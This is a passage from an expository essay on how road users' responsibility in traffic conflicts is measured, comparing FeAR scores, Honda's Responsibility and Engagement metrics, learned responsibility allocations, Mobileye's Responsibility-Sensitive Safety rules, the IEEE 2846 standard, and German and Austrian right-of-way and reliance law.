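This happens because FeAR changes only one agent's move at a time. Two sets of moves can each be safe while a mixture of them is not, as when half the people in a corridor keep left and the other half keep right. The group version that George and colleagues published in 2026 could remove the crash between agents 2 and 3 by switching both agents to their default moves at once. Another remedy would be to stop treating a crash as freeing up space.

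### Slowing down as an assertive move

George and colleagues use constant velocity as the baseline in the crossing where an agent gets in the other's way by slowing down. They give agent 1 a score of +0.1 towards agent 2 when it slows down and −0.2 when it speeds up, and present this as counter to the intuition that fast movement is assertive. The result could be due to the geometry of the crossing, or it could be a sign that constant velocity is the wrong norm.

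The scores help separate the two explanations. Suppose both cases start from the same positions and speeds, and agent 2's feasible area is 1 if agent 1 holds its speed. The area is then 0.9 if agent 1 slows down and 1.2 if it speeds up. These three numbers are enough to calculate agent 1's scores under other defaults.

| Default for agent 1 | Slows down | Holds speed | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
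| Hold speed | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Slow down | 0 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Speed up | +0.25 | +0.17 | 0 |

The norm determines which action scores zero, but it doesn't change how the three actions rank. In FeAR generally, as long as everyone else's moves stay the same, a new default for one agent can change the signs of its scores, but it can't make a more restrictive action score lower than a less restrictive one.

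The geometry therefore determines the order of the scores, while the norm determines whether they are positive or negative. Constant velocity is a poor norm if agent 1 faces a give-way line, and a better one would excuse agent 1 for slowing down. But that norm would also rate a driver who speeds across the line as more courteous than before, at −0.33. No choice of default can make speeding up count as assertive here. People object to the speeding driver because the other driver can't be sure that the car will clear the junction in time, and because a crash at higher speed does more harm. Neither objection affects the score, since FeAR takes each agent's acceleration as known and treats all collisions alike.

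Two other cases with the same baseline need a better norm. In one, an agent accelerates towards the agent ahead, which brakes a third as hard, and they collide. The rear agent scores +0.5 and the front agent +0.2, so the front agent shares responsibility because it braked lightly, and its score would be the same if it had braked for a red light. In the other, two agents accelerate past each other on paths that never cross, and they score +0.2 and +0.1. Most measures of traffic conflict, such as time to collision, are undefined here. FeAR's ability to give a score is an advantage if the agents passed uncomfortably close, but drivers in opposite lanes routinely pass each other this way without objection.

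### Credit for getting out of the way

Wenzel and Probst (2025), researchers at Honda, use the same constant-velocity baseline in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* to identify robots that never give way. Such robots can look safe because people dodge them. In a simulation, a robot and a person start 20 metres apart and have to swap places. The usual measures of distance and time to collision are identical whether the robot or the person does all the dodging. A robot that never gives way even scores better on smoothness, since it never changes speed.

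Wenzel and Probst therefore predict how close the two would come if both held their present velocities. If *d* is the predicted distance between their centres and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are their radii, the conflict potential is

1 − *d* / (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>)

or zero if they would miss each other. For example, two agents with radii of half a metre have a conflict potential of 0.8 if their centres would pass 0.2 metres apart. If one of them steps aside and raises this to 0.6 metres, the potential falls to 0.4. At each time step, an agent's contribution is the difference between the actual conflict potential and what it would have been if the agent had kept its velocity from the step before. Its Responsibility is its share in reducing the conflict over the whole encounter.

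"Responsibility" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in FeAR. An agent with 100 per cent Responsibility did all the work of avoiding a collision, so a high value is to its credit.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, extended the measure by giving the conflict more weight as the closest encounter approaches, starting 12 seconds before it. They also added a second measure, Engagement, for an agent's share in making the conflict worse. Two people who walk straight at each other get no Engagement, because Probst and colleagues hold that everyone has a right to carry on as before. They attribute the growing conflict to "time", along with any conflict that neither agent resolves.

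In one test, a robot moving at 1 metre per second catches up with Alice, who is walking at half that speed.

| Who responds | Robot's Responsibility | Alice's Responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | Collision |
| Only Alice | 0% | 100% | Alice jumps aside |
| Only the robot | 100% | 0% | The robot goes round her |
| Both | 64% | 35% | Both move aside |

If the two met head-on, the first three rows would be the same and only the last would change, to 50 per cent each. But the two cases call for different judgements. Alice can't be expected to see a robot coming from behind, so her zero in the third row is acceptable, whereas someone who ignores an oncoming robot is being careless or unfriendly. Probst and colleagues make this point too, and warn that their values have no direct normative interpretation without context. They plan to compare the values with recorded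 human movements and to ask people what they expect. A rule that the overtaker must keep clear would provide much of the missing context.

Their test with a group resembles the encounter between agent 1 and the pair. The robot meets Alice and Bob head-on, and its average Responsibility is 57 per cent if it passes to the left of both, 33 per cent if it passes between them and 55 per cent if it passes to the right of both. Probst and colleagues also consider the left-hand route the best and the middle one the worst. The agreement is encouraging, but the Responsibility ranking depends on where Alice and Bob are standing. A local rule to keep right would not change the numbers, though it might well change which route people prefer.

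The baseline in these measures also moves with the agent. A pedestrian who turns into someone's path gets Engagement for the turn, but the new course becomes the reference at the next time step. A driver following a winding lane would constantly count as changing behaviour, and Probst and colleagues say the measures work best in open space. They also admit that the time weighting makes early reactions count for less than late ones. A driver who slows down early gets less credit than one who swerves at the last moment.

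### Courtesy compared with three alternatives

Years before either metric, a group at Berkeley had found that the choice of baseline could decide which car goes first. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, worried that automated cars were learning to cut people off because their planners considered only their own safety, speed and comfort. They added a penalty for inconvenience. If *C*<sub>H</sub> is the human driver's cost under the robot's plan and *C*<sub>alt</sub> is the lowest cost the human could have had in some alternative, the penalty is

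max(0, *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>alt</sub>)

multiplied by a weight that sets how courteous the robot is. The robot gets no bonus for leaving the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this by the finding that people mind losses more than they value gains. FeAR, by contrast, does give credit for this.

They tried three alternatives: the robot is absent, the robot does all it can to help the human, or the robot carries on as it was. When the robot changes lanes in front of a human or turns left across the human's path, all three lead to the same result, because the human would have driven on undisturbed in each.

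The three baselines lead to different behaviour when the human wants to turn right and the robot is approaching from the left. If the baseline is no robot, or a fully helpful one, the human would have turned at once. Making the human wait is then an inconvenience, so a courteous robot slows down. If the baseline is a robot that carries on at its present speed, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous robot can go first without causing inconvenience, and it does. If the human faces a give-way sign, the law would also require this order, but only by coincidence, because the robot's calculation would be the same if the sign faced the robot.

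Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive courteously, using recordings of lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted one model with the courtesy penalty and one without it to 100 lane changes, then tested both on 53 others. The model with the penalty came much closer to what the drivers did. This is reasonable evidence that drivers consider the people behind them, but it probably doesn't show which alternative they have in mind, since the three alternatives usually agree when a driver changes lanes.

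### Learning who gives way

In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to learn from recorded driving how two cars divide responsibility for meeting a shared safety requirement. They calculate how close the cars would come within a second if both held their speed and direction, and they require that this distance not shrink too quickly. An even split would give each car half of the work of meeting the requirement, and the model learns how much more or less than half each car takes on.

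Recordings don't show whether a driver braked out of preference or because safety required it. Cosner and colleagues therefore look for the largest responsibility compatible with what the drivers did. In effect, they assume that drivers do little more than they have to, so where drivers are generous, the estimated responsibility will include some of that generosity.

The model, trained on driving in Boston, gave a car behind more responsibility than the car in front, and it made a car stopped at a junction responsible for not interfering with one already crossing. Both results resemble traffic law, although nobody had programmed any rules. The model did less well with a crash in which one car turned into a road while another, already on that road, kept accelerating towards it. Cosner and colleagues call the turning car irresponsible but conclude that the other car was "ultimately culpable",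 because it violated its share of the requirement by more just before the crash. A priority rule would assign more of the blame to the turning car. They acknowledge that their reading is subjective and suggest adding traffic rules.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wants to do. Each agent has a desired control, which is the acceleration and steering it would choose, and a weight γ for how reluctant it is to depart from that control. In the simplest case, two agents have weights that sum to 1, and each agent's share of the total adjustment is 1 minus its own weight. A driver with a weight of 0.8 therefore makes a fifth of the adjustment, and the other driver makes the rest.

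Their data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. Nobody had recorded what the drivers wanted, so Remy and colleagues wrote the desired controls by hand. They assumed that both drivers wanted to reach the other lane, the one in front wanted to speed up, and the one behind wanted to hold their speed. The trained model assigned less responsibility to the faster car, since drivers who started behind but were going faster tended to overtake and the slower drivers let them. This is almost the reverse of the Boston finding that the car behind has more responsibility. The results don't contradict each other, because the manoeuvres and definitions differ, but neither could serve as a general norm for cars behind.

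A desired control is also a questionable default for judging anyone. A driver who wants to force a way through but eases off slightly at the last moment counts as somewhat responsible for departing from the desired control, while a driver who never wanted to push in gets no credit for holding back. George and colleagues object that such models don't measure causal responsibility and suggest training them on FeAR scores, which would help only after someone had chosen FeAR's default moves.

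Later work has made the allocations more flexible without settling what the default should be. When both cars in the simulation started level and at the same speed, sometimes one went first and sometimes the other, and Remy and colleagues' model gave each half the responsibility wherever they were. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* therefore learns a range of possible allocations for each scene. The method still needs a desired control, which can be constant velocity or the best route to the agent's goal with nobody else around. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) lets the designer set the division with a single number.

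*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) examines who goes first when a vehicle meets a pedestrian. Usually it is whoever has the advantage in starting position and speed. But when neither has a head start, the vehicle is more likely to go first, because a collision would harm the pedestrian more. If this pattern became the default move, a pedestrian who stepped out first would count as assertive only because pedestrians are more vulnerable in a crash.

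## Mobileye's rules for who had to give way

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, wrote its norm as formulas, whereas models trained on recorded traffic learn theirs from what the recorded drivers did. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls Mobileye's norm Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS limits how a road user may accelerate, brake and steer once another is too close. If the two then collide, whoever broke the limits is responsible.

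Mobileye's researchers started from the fact that a self-driving car can't avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it. They also didn't believe that test driving could prove a car safe enough. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they wanted a thousandth of that rate. Demonstrating it would take some 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the software. They therefore aimed for a car that might be in accidents but would never cause one, so they had to define what it means to cause an accident. They present the definition as a formal version of common sense about blame, not of the law.

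### From safe distance to responsibility

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The gap is safe if the rear car could avoid a collision in a bad but reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone should expect, while the rear car keeps speeding up until its driver responds and then brakes only as hard as it must. Let *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> be the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* the response time, *a* the strongest acceleration allowed during that time, *b*<sub>min</sub> the least braking required of the rear car and *b*<sub>max</sub> the hardest braking allowed to the front car. The smallest safe gap is

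*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its driver responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Responsibility follows in four steps:

1. The situation is *dangerous* while the gap is smaller than the safe distance. If the cars can also move sideways, the gap between them must be too small in both directions.
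2. The *blame time* is the last moment before the danger began.
3. From then on, each driver owes a *proper response*. The rear driver may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the car stops or the gap is safe again. The front driver may brake, but no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>.
4. If the cars collide, any driver who broke these limits after the blame time is responsible. Both drivers can be.

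Two drivers who start at a safe distance and keep to the limits can't collide, because the safe distance allows for the worst case the limits permit. RSS therefore meets George and colleagues' requirement that nobody should collide if everyone follows the baseline. It also follows that at least one driver is responsible for every collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues look forward to a "utopia" without accidents once every road user complies.

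A car can also follow RSS when other cars don't. At each moment, either the situation is not dangerous or the car is already making its proper response, so it is never responsible for a crash, though others may still hit it. If several cars come too close at once, it can satisfy all the limits by braking.

The blame time lets RSS take recent events into account, whereas FeAR scores only a single instant. Under RSS, a driver who moved up close behind another car ten seconds ago and has stayed there since is still responsible for not having braked.

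### The norm inside the numbers

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, the safe gap is 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. If it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder, the third term falls to 24.1 and the safe gap to about 26 metres, so requiring harder braking in an emergency lets drivers follow more closely beforehand. A driver following at 30 metres is in a dangerous situation under the first setting and ought to be braking already, but may carry on under the second.

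The other settings matter too:

| Response time | Front car may brake at up to | Rear car must brake at least at | Safe gap at 15 m/s | A gap of 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 38.1 m | Dangerous |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 26.0 m | Safe |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 29.6 m | Just safe |
| 1 s | 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40.9 m | Dangerous |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 25.7 m | Safe |

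The last row could describe a car driven by a computer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect self-driving cars to respond faster and brake better than people, and they allow separate settings for the two, as well as for wet or icy roads. A gap that is dangerous when a person drives the rear car could then be safe when a computer does. The upper limits on acceleration and braking stand for the most extreme behaviour one could reasonably expect of a road user, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say these need not be physical limits.

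These settings can reverse the verdict on a crash even when the drivers' actions are the same. Suppose the two cars are 30 metres apart, both travelling at 15 m/s, and the rear car is speeding up at 2 m/s² when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The rear driver takes a second to respond, brakes at 5 m/s² and hits the front car at about 10 km/h. Under the settings in the second row of the table, the rear driver is solely responsible because they should have braked at 6 m/s² or harder. Under those in the third row, the rear driver braked hard enough, and the front driver is solely responsible because they should have braked at no more than 5 m/s².

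Part of the right-of-way norm is built into the structure of the rules rather than their numerical values. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both must brake, but the one in its correct lane may brake more gently. If a car reverses towards a parking space and the car behind runs into it, the usual rule about rear-end crashes does not apply, because the two were moving towards each other. Both choices are easy to accept, but few people have intuitions about whether a driver should brake at 4 or 6 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave those values to regulators.

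### Right of way is "given, not taken"

Cars on crossing routes share no lane, so RSS usually treats the car nearer to the place where the routes cross as the one in front. One route often has priority over the other because of a sign, a traffic light or the type of road. The two cars are at a safe distance if any of three conditions holds, and the proper response depends on which condition held just before the danger began.

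| Why the cars were safe until then | Who must brake |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could still stop before entering the other route | The car without priority; the other may drive normally |
| The car behind could stop in time even if the one in front braked hard | The car behind, even if it has priority |
| The cars could not reach the crossing point at the same time | Both |

Priority alone decides who had to give way only in the first row. Once the car without priority can no longer stop before reaching the other route, the answer depends on whether the other driver has room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarize this by saying that right of way is "given, not taken". In their example, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green with enough distance to stop must brake, because the green light gives that driver's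 route priority but doesn't permit hitting a car already in the junction.

In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) used a similar case to answer critics who suspected RSS was meant to protect manufacturers from liability. A self-driving car that had a green light and hit a vehicle blocking the junction would be at fault, even if the other driver had run a red light.

The rule is harder to accept when a driver pushes in on purpose. Suppose a driver with priority is approaching at 15 m/s when another car pulls out slowly from a stop sign 45 metres ahead. The driver with priority never brakes, and the cars collide. With the response time and acceleration used above, a car at this speed needs about 52 metres to stop if it must brake at 4 m/s² and about 40 metres if it must brake at 6 m/s².

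Under the first setting, 45 metres is too close for the driver with priority to stop. The situation becomes dangerous as soon as the driver who pulled out can't stop short of the junction, so that driver should have braked and is responsible. Under the second setting, the cars are still at a safe distance at that point, and the danger begins only when the driver with priority comes within about 40 metres. The driver with priority should then have braked and is solely responsible, even though the other driver ignored the stop sign.

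Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies RSS to 37 crash types listed by the US road-safety agency. These types account for about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. One is a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. Under RSS, the oncoming driver is to blame if they had time to stop and didn't. Mobileye accepts that people would often also blame the driver who turned.

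Its defence is that RSS never excuses a self-driving car that people would blame. The defence holds if the self-driving car has priority, since RSS then makes it more careful than the right of way alone would. It fails if the self-driving car turns across the other's path, because people would put some of the blame on the turning car, but under RSS it bears none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had called a model sound only if its findings that the self-driving car is not responsible always clearly agree with common sense, and this case doesn't meet that standard. Shashua had also challenged critics to find a crash where RSS and common sense disagree, and reported that the 37 types had produced none, but the analysis Mobileye then published describes one.

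There is a practical reason for the rule. In dense traffic, a car that waited until nobody on the main road had to slow down might never get out, so it must be able to merge where the others can stop in time. This is a reason to permit some merges, but it doesn't require freeing every merging driver from responsibility. RSS could still require the driver with priority to brake, and add a limit on entering against a stop sign. Both drivers could then share responsibility, as they already can when one car follows another.

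### Pedestrians and people out of sight

The rules give pedestrians their own routes and priorities. At a zebra crossing with lights, a driver with a green light may assume that a pedestrian facing a red light will stay on the pavement, and need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out anyway while the car is at a safe distance, the driver must brake. If the car is already closer than the safe distance and hits the pedestrian, the driver is not responsible.

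The braking setting determines the outcome of hard cases here too. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If drivers must brake at 6 m/s², this driver has room to stop and must do so. If they need only brake at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 52 metres and the driver is excused. Yet a driver who held a steady speed for a second and then braked at 4 m/s² would stop in about 43 metres. The other 9 metres come from the assumption that the car speeds up during the response time. That assumption is cautious when used to set how far back drivers must stay, but here it means that a driver who could have stopped is excused.

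On residential streets, pedestrians have priority, and cars must be able to stop before they enter a pedestrian's possible path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian responds in half a second and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². Cars must therefore stay out of a 50-centimetre radius around someone standing still. They say that the same assumptions give about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, and Mobileye repeats the figure, but the formula gives only about 5. If a car crosses the runner's path 10 metres ahead, the driver should not have entered according to the larger figure, whereas the smaller one implies that the runner had room to stop and is responsible for any collision.

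Drivers also have to make assumptions about people they can't see. A car leaving a car park with a blocked view could never pull out if it had to allow for any possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a maximum reasonable speed for the unseen car, and suggest 60 km/h on a street with a limit of 30 km/h. A driver who goes faster than this is solely responsible if the two collide. Someone doing 55 km/h on that street is well over the legal limit, but RSS still requires other drivers to allow for that speed.

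The hardest case is a child who may run out from behind a parked car. If a car had to be able to stop for any such child, it would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 metres away from the parked cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as too defensive. They propose instead that the driver is not responsible if two conditions hold: the car does not accelerate and brakes properly once the child comes into view, and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. A car that passes at a sideways distance *x* can guarantee this by driving at no more than

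*b*<sub>min</sub> (−*ρ* + √(*ρ*² + 2*x*/*b*<sub>min</sub>))

With a response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s², a car can stop within 5 metres from about 12.5 km/h and within 2 metres from about 6 km/h. Most human drivers would consider those speeds low, and they would make any impact gentler. Comparing the car's speed with the pedestrian's is still an odd way to decide who is responsible. A child who runs into the side of a slow car may well have caused the collision, but few people would expect the child to have known the rule.

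### When breaking the limits helps someone

George and colleagues object that a driver may help other people by departing from the proper response. They say RSS counts every departure as negative, while their own metric gives credit for leaving others more room. This overstates the difference, because RSS assigns responsibility only after a collision. If a helpful departure doesn't lead to a collision, RSS assigns neither blame nor credit for it.

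The two approaches give different results when a departure helps one person and harms another. Suppose a car is too close to the one ahead and has a lorry close behind. It must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, but its driver brakes at 3 m/s² to give the lorry more room, and hits the car ahead. Under RSS, the driver is responsible, regardless of the room left for the lorry. FeAR, with braking at 4 m/s² as the default, would give the driver two scores, assertive towards the car ahead and courteous towards the lorry. These scores describe what the driver did more fully, but they don't establish which effect matters more.

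George and colleagues suggest using the proper response as the *Move de Rigueur*, but FeAR needs a single move and RSS gives a range. The driver in the middle must brake at no less than 4 m/s² to protect the car ahead and no more than 8 m/s² to protect the lorry. If the default is 4, a driver who brakes at 8 counts as assertive towards the lorry, and if it is 8, a driver who brakes at 4 counts as assertive towards the car ahead, even though RSS permits both. The default is even vaguer for a driver with priority at a junction, who may "drive normally". One solution would be to compare each action with the nearest one that RSS permits, so that any action within the limits scores zero.

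Shashua explains that RSS lets a self-driving car break traffic law to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, as long as this doesn't risk causing another. The car isn't allowed to choose a minor crash to avoid a severe one, because it can't know enough to compare them, such as whether there is a baby in the back seat of the car it would hit.

Shashua also mentions "blame transitivity", an option Mobileye left out, which would make whoever started a chain of events responsible for all the crashes in it. Without it, RSS assigns blame between two cars at a time. Suppose a blue car pushes into a junction, a yellow car brakes for it, and a red car runs into the yellow one from behind. If the yellow car braked within its limit, the red car's driver alone is responsible for the crash, because the blue car hit nobody.

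### Drivers who have never heard of RSS

George and colleagues objected to RSS on the grounds that some human drivers will not know the prescribed response or manage it. Part of the answer is that RSS guarantees that a self-driving car following it will not be responsible for a crash, whatever other drivers know or do, though it may be in more crashes. Human drivers also don't have to calculate a safe distance, because a driver who leaves a generous gap and brakes firmly when the car ahead does will usually follow RSS without having heard of it.

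The objection is stronger when the formulas are used to judge people. The settings can vary with the road and with the kind of driver, human or computer, but not with the individual. If the minimum is 4 m/s², a novice who brakes at 3.9 is responsible and one who brakes at 4.1 is not. Such a threshold is useful for checking a machine, which can measure its own braking, but as a default for people it is more precise than any human driver could aim for.

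### Crashes that are nobody's fault but one's neighbour's

A car could satisfy RSS and still make the roads more dangerous. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes more suddenly or harder than people do. Human drivers, who are used to following other humans, keep hitting it from behind. Every crash is the fault of the driver behind, yet the robotaxi is in twice as many crashes as a human driver would be. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost thirty years, doubts that anyone would call such a car safer or choose to ride in it.

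Koopman is writing about how companies count crashes and doesn't mention RSS, but the example fits it closely. RSS limits how hard the front car may brake, and the limit is the same whether or not the car has a reason to brake. With a limit of 8 m/s² and a required gap of 38 metres, a robotaxi could brake at 7 m/s² for a shadow on the road, and a driver following at 30 metres who ran into it would be solely responsible under RSS. A lower limit would prevent this, but it would also count against cars that had to brake hard for a child. Most people would want to know why the car braked, but the formulas don't take the reason into account.

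Shashua replied to an earlier version of this worry that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as avoiding blame. RSS does include duties to avoid accidents. A self-driving car must brake for someone who runs a red light if it has room to stop. If another car cuts in too closely, the driver behind must make a "minimal evasive effort" by braking moderately, even though the other driver created the danger. These rules cover other people's mistakes, but not a robotaxi that surprises people without breaking any limit.

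Koopman also distrusts robotaxi companies' accounts of who was to blame, because the companies hold most of the evidence and have a strong incentive to interpret it in their own favour. In one crash, a robotaxi turned in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault. In Koopman's view, this did not make the turn any less dangerous. An advantage of RSS is that its published formulas would make such claims easier to check, but outsiders would also need the recorded speeds and distances, as well as agreed settings.

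The alternative is to count crashes without asking who caused them. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles involved, so each vehicle in a three-vehicle crash gets a third of a death, whether it caused the crash or was standing still. This method needs no default move, and the shares add up to the number of people killed. It is a sound way to measure whether the roads are getting safer, but it doesn't identify who made them dangerous. Koopman would accept a second measure based on blame if someone could assign the blame objectively and openly. Comparing the two would show whether robotaxis prevent crashes or only shift the blame for them to human drivers.

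### From proper response to foreseeable behaviour

Mobileye wanted regulators and other companies to adopt RSS, and its owner at the time, Intel, took it to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. In a press release, *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), Intel offered RSS as the starting point for a new standard, IEEE 2846. The standard was meant to include a mathematical model of how automated vehicles should make decisions and tests to check whether a vehicle conformed. Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye led the working group, and IEEE expected a first version within a year.

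The standard, published in April 2022, is more modest. According to IEEE's working-group page, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its non-binding part includes ideas close to those in RSS. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) lists features that safety models may share, such as defining hazardous situations and proper responses, and distinguishing the road user who starts a conflict from the one who responds.

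This changes what the limits mean. In RSS, the hardest braking expected of a front car is also the hardest it may use in a dangerous situation without becoming responsible. In the standard, the corresponding figure only describes what a developer should be ready for. IEEE defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", so the definition depends on how often drivers do something, not on whether they should. Under the assumptions of its junction scenario, traffic law assigns the right of way, and others may violate it or give it up. A developer must therefore allow for drivers who run red lights, but nobody could use running the light as the default move when judging such a driver.

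The standard also does not set values for the limits on braking, turning and response time. The overview gives them as symbols and cites only two figures from existing regulations. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allow a vehicle to assume that those in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s². The two figures serve different purposes, but if each were used as the limit for a front car, the safe gap in the earlier example would be 29.6 metres with the first and 40.9 metres with the second.

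The figures for pedestrians differ even more. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents, and its overview lists an average of 1.8 m/s for jaywalkers at junctions in one source, a maximum of 4.6 m/s in the same source and a running maximum of 12.4 m/s elsewhere. With the pedestrian settings that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, the safe distance would be about 3 metres at 1.8 m/s, 10 metres at 4.6 m/s and 51 metres at 12.4 m/s. A car that had to keep 51 metres from pedestrians could hardly drive through a town, but 3 metres would be too close to many of the people who run.

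Mobileye's part in the standard seems to have shrunk. In a June status report, IEEE (2022) thanked Weast, who had stepped down as chair, and named Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo as acting chair. IEEE's report for May 2026 lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye or Intel (IEEE, 2026). The report does not name the four nonvoting companies.

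An amendment published in May 2026 extends the standard to more kinds of road user and, according to IEEE, more situations involving lane changes. A guidance document from April 2025 explains how to decide which assumptions apply in a scene, update them as the scene develops and find suitable values for them. Developers still choose the values, so two companies could both follow the guidance and disagree about whether a gap of 30 metres is safe.

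## Priority law written as logic, and the right to rely on others

IEEE's standard takes the right of way from traffic law, which imposes duties on both drivers, including the one with priority. The main international text is the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty agreed in Vienna that commits its members to similar rules of the road. Germany's traffic code is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), used here as amended through August 2023. Each US state has its own code, and section 21802 of California's Vehicle Code covers stop signs.

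| Text | The driver who must yield | The driver with priority |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Must not go on if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly | Must take extra care near a junction, and stay out of it if they would probably have to stop inside |
| German StVO | Must show in good time, especially by driving at a moderate speed, that they will wait; may go on only if they can see that the other driver will be neither endangered nor substantially impeded | Must give up priority if the traffic situation requires it |
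| California | Must yield to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard | Must yield once the other driver has yielded and starts to enter |

None of the three makes "wait until the road is empty" the default move. If the yellow car in George and colleagues' junction had priority and only had to slow down slightly, the blue car gave way properly under the Convention, because it didn't force the yellow car to slow abruptly. The blue car affected the yellow one but stayed within the limits of its own default move.

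The German duty to give up priority is close to Mobileye's idea that right of way is "given, not taken", but German law adds that a waiting driver may count on being let through only after reaching an understanding with the driver who has priority. A main-road driver does not give up priority just by slowing down. In California, priority can pass from one driver to the other without such an understanding, so both drivers' default moves depend on whether the approaching car was an immediate hazard when the other one entered.

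In Germany, whoever comes from the right goes first where no sign applies. If four cars reach a crossroads at once, each has another on its right, so all four must wait. Under this baseline the cars don't collide, but none can cross until one driver waves another through.

German law also has rules for two of the earlier cases that lacked one. A driver in front may not brake hard without a compelling reason, so a robotaxi that brakes at 7 m/s² for a shadow has probably departed from its default, even though RSS would allow it. Where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time just before the road narrows. A driver who closes the gap there breaks a rule, while one who closes it to a car from a side road may only be going against custom. The Convention has no such merging rule, as Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) note in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for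 Machine Interpretability*.

### Counting on others to obey

Courts in German-speaking countries apply the principle of reliance (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), under which road users may count on others to obey the rules unless there are signs to the contrary. Without it, a driver on a main road would have to slow down at every side street in case someone made a mistake. The principle also applies outside traffic. Universität Bonn's *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz* quotes a Stuttgart court that applied it to a fatal fire started by an arsonist who lit renovation waste piled up in a stairwell.

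Austria's traffic code includes the principle in a section that the legal database JUSLINE reproduces as *§ 3 StVO 1960* (1960). The exceptions are children, people with a white stick or yellow armband marking a visual impairment, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake for these people, to rule out any danger to them. The German code imposes the same duty towards children, people in need of help and older people. A pedestrian's old age alone therefore changes a driver's default move in Germany but not in Austria.

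Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH, 1970), held that a driver who approaches children walking at the roadside must slow almost to walking pace, and that 40 km/h is too fast. But according to the OGH (1974), the exception for children applies only where the circumstances suggest that children may use the road. Mobileye's rule for hidden pedestrians sets a safe passing speed beside any parked car, whereas the Austrian default changes only once a driver has reason to expect a child.

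The principle also limits what counts as carelessness. The OGH (1994) links it to "permitted risk", the idea that people may lawfully create some of the danger in traffic. A driver who relies on others as the rules allow has therefore not been careless, even if somebody then breaks a rule and gets hurt. However, the OGH (1962) ruled that only drivers who have themselves taken the care that traffic safety demands may invoke the principle.

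A collision between a bus and a car shows how the principle can settle who caused what. In proceedings published by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association, one court found that the car driver had failed to give way at a sign. The bus driver had been going slowly and was entitled to trust that the car would stop in time. When the court weighed each driver's contribution, it counted only the car driver's breach.

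The bus driver's default was to drive on, and the driver did so. If the default had been to slow down for any car that might not stop, as an especially careful driver would, the bus driver might have had to take a share of the responsibility. The result also depended on whether the bus still had priority after crossing the broken line along the edge of the carriageway. The court held that the bus stop belonged to the main road, because the bus had to reach it on its journey along that road.

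### A speeding driver and a red light

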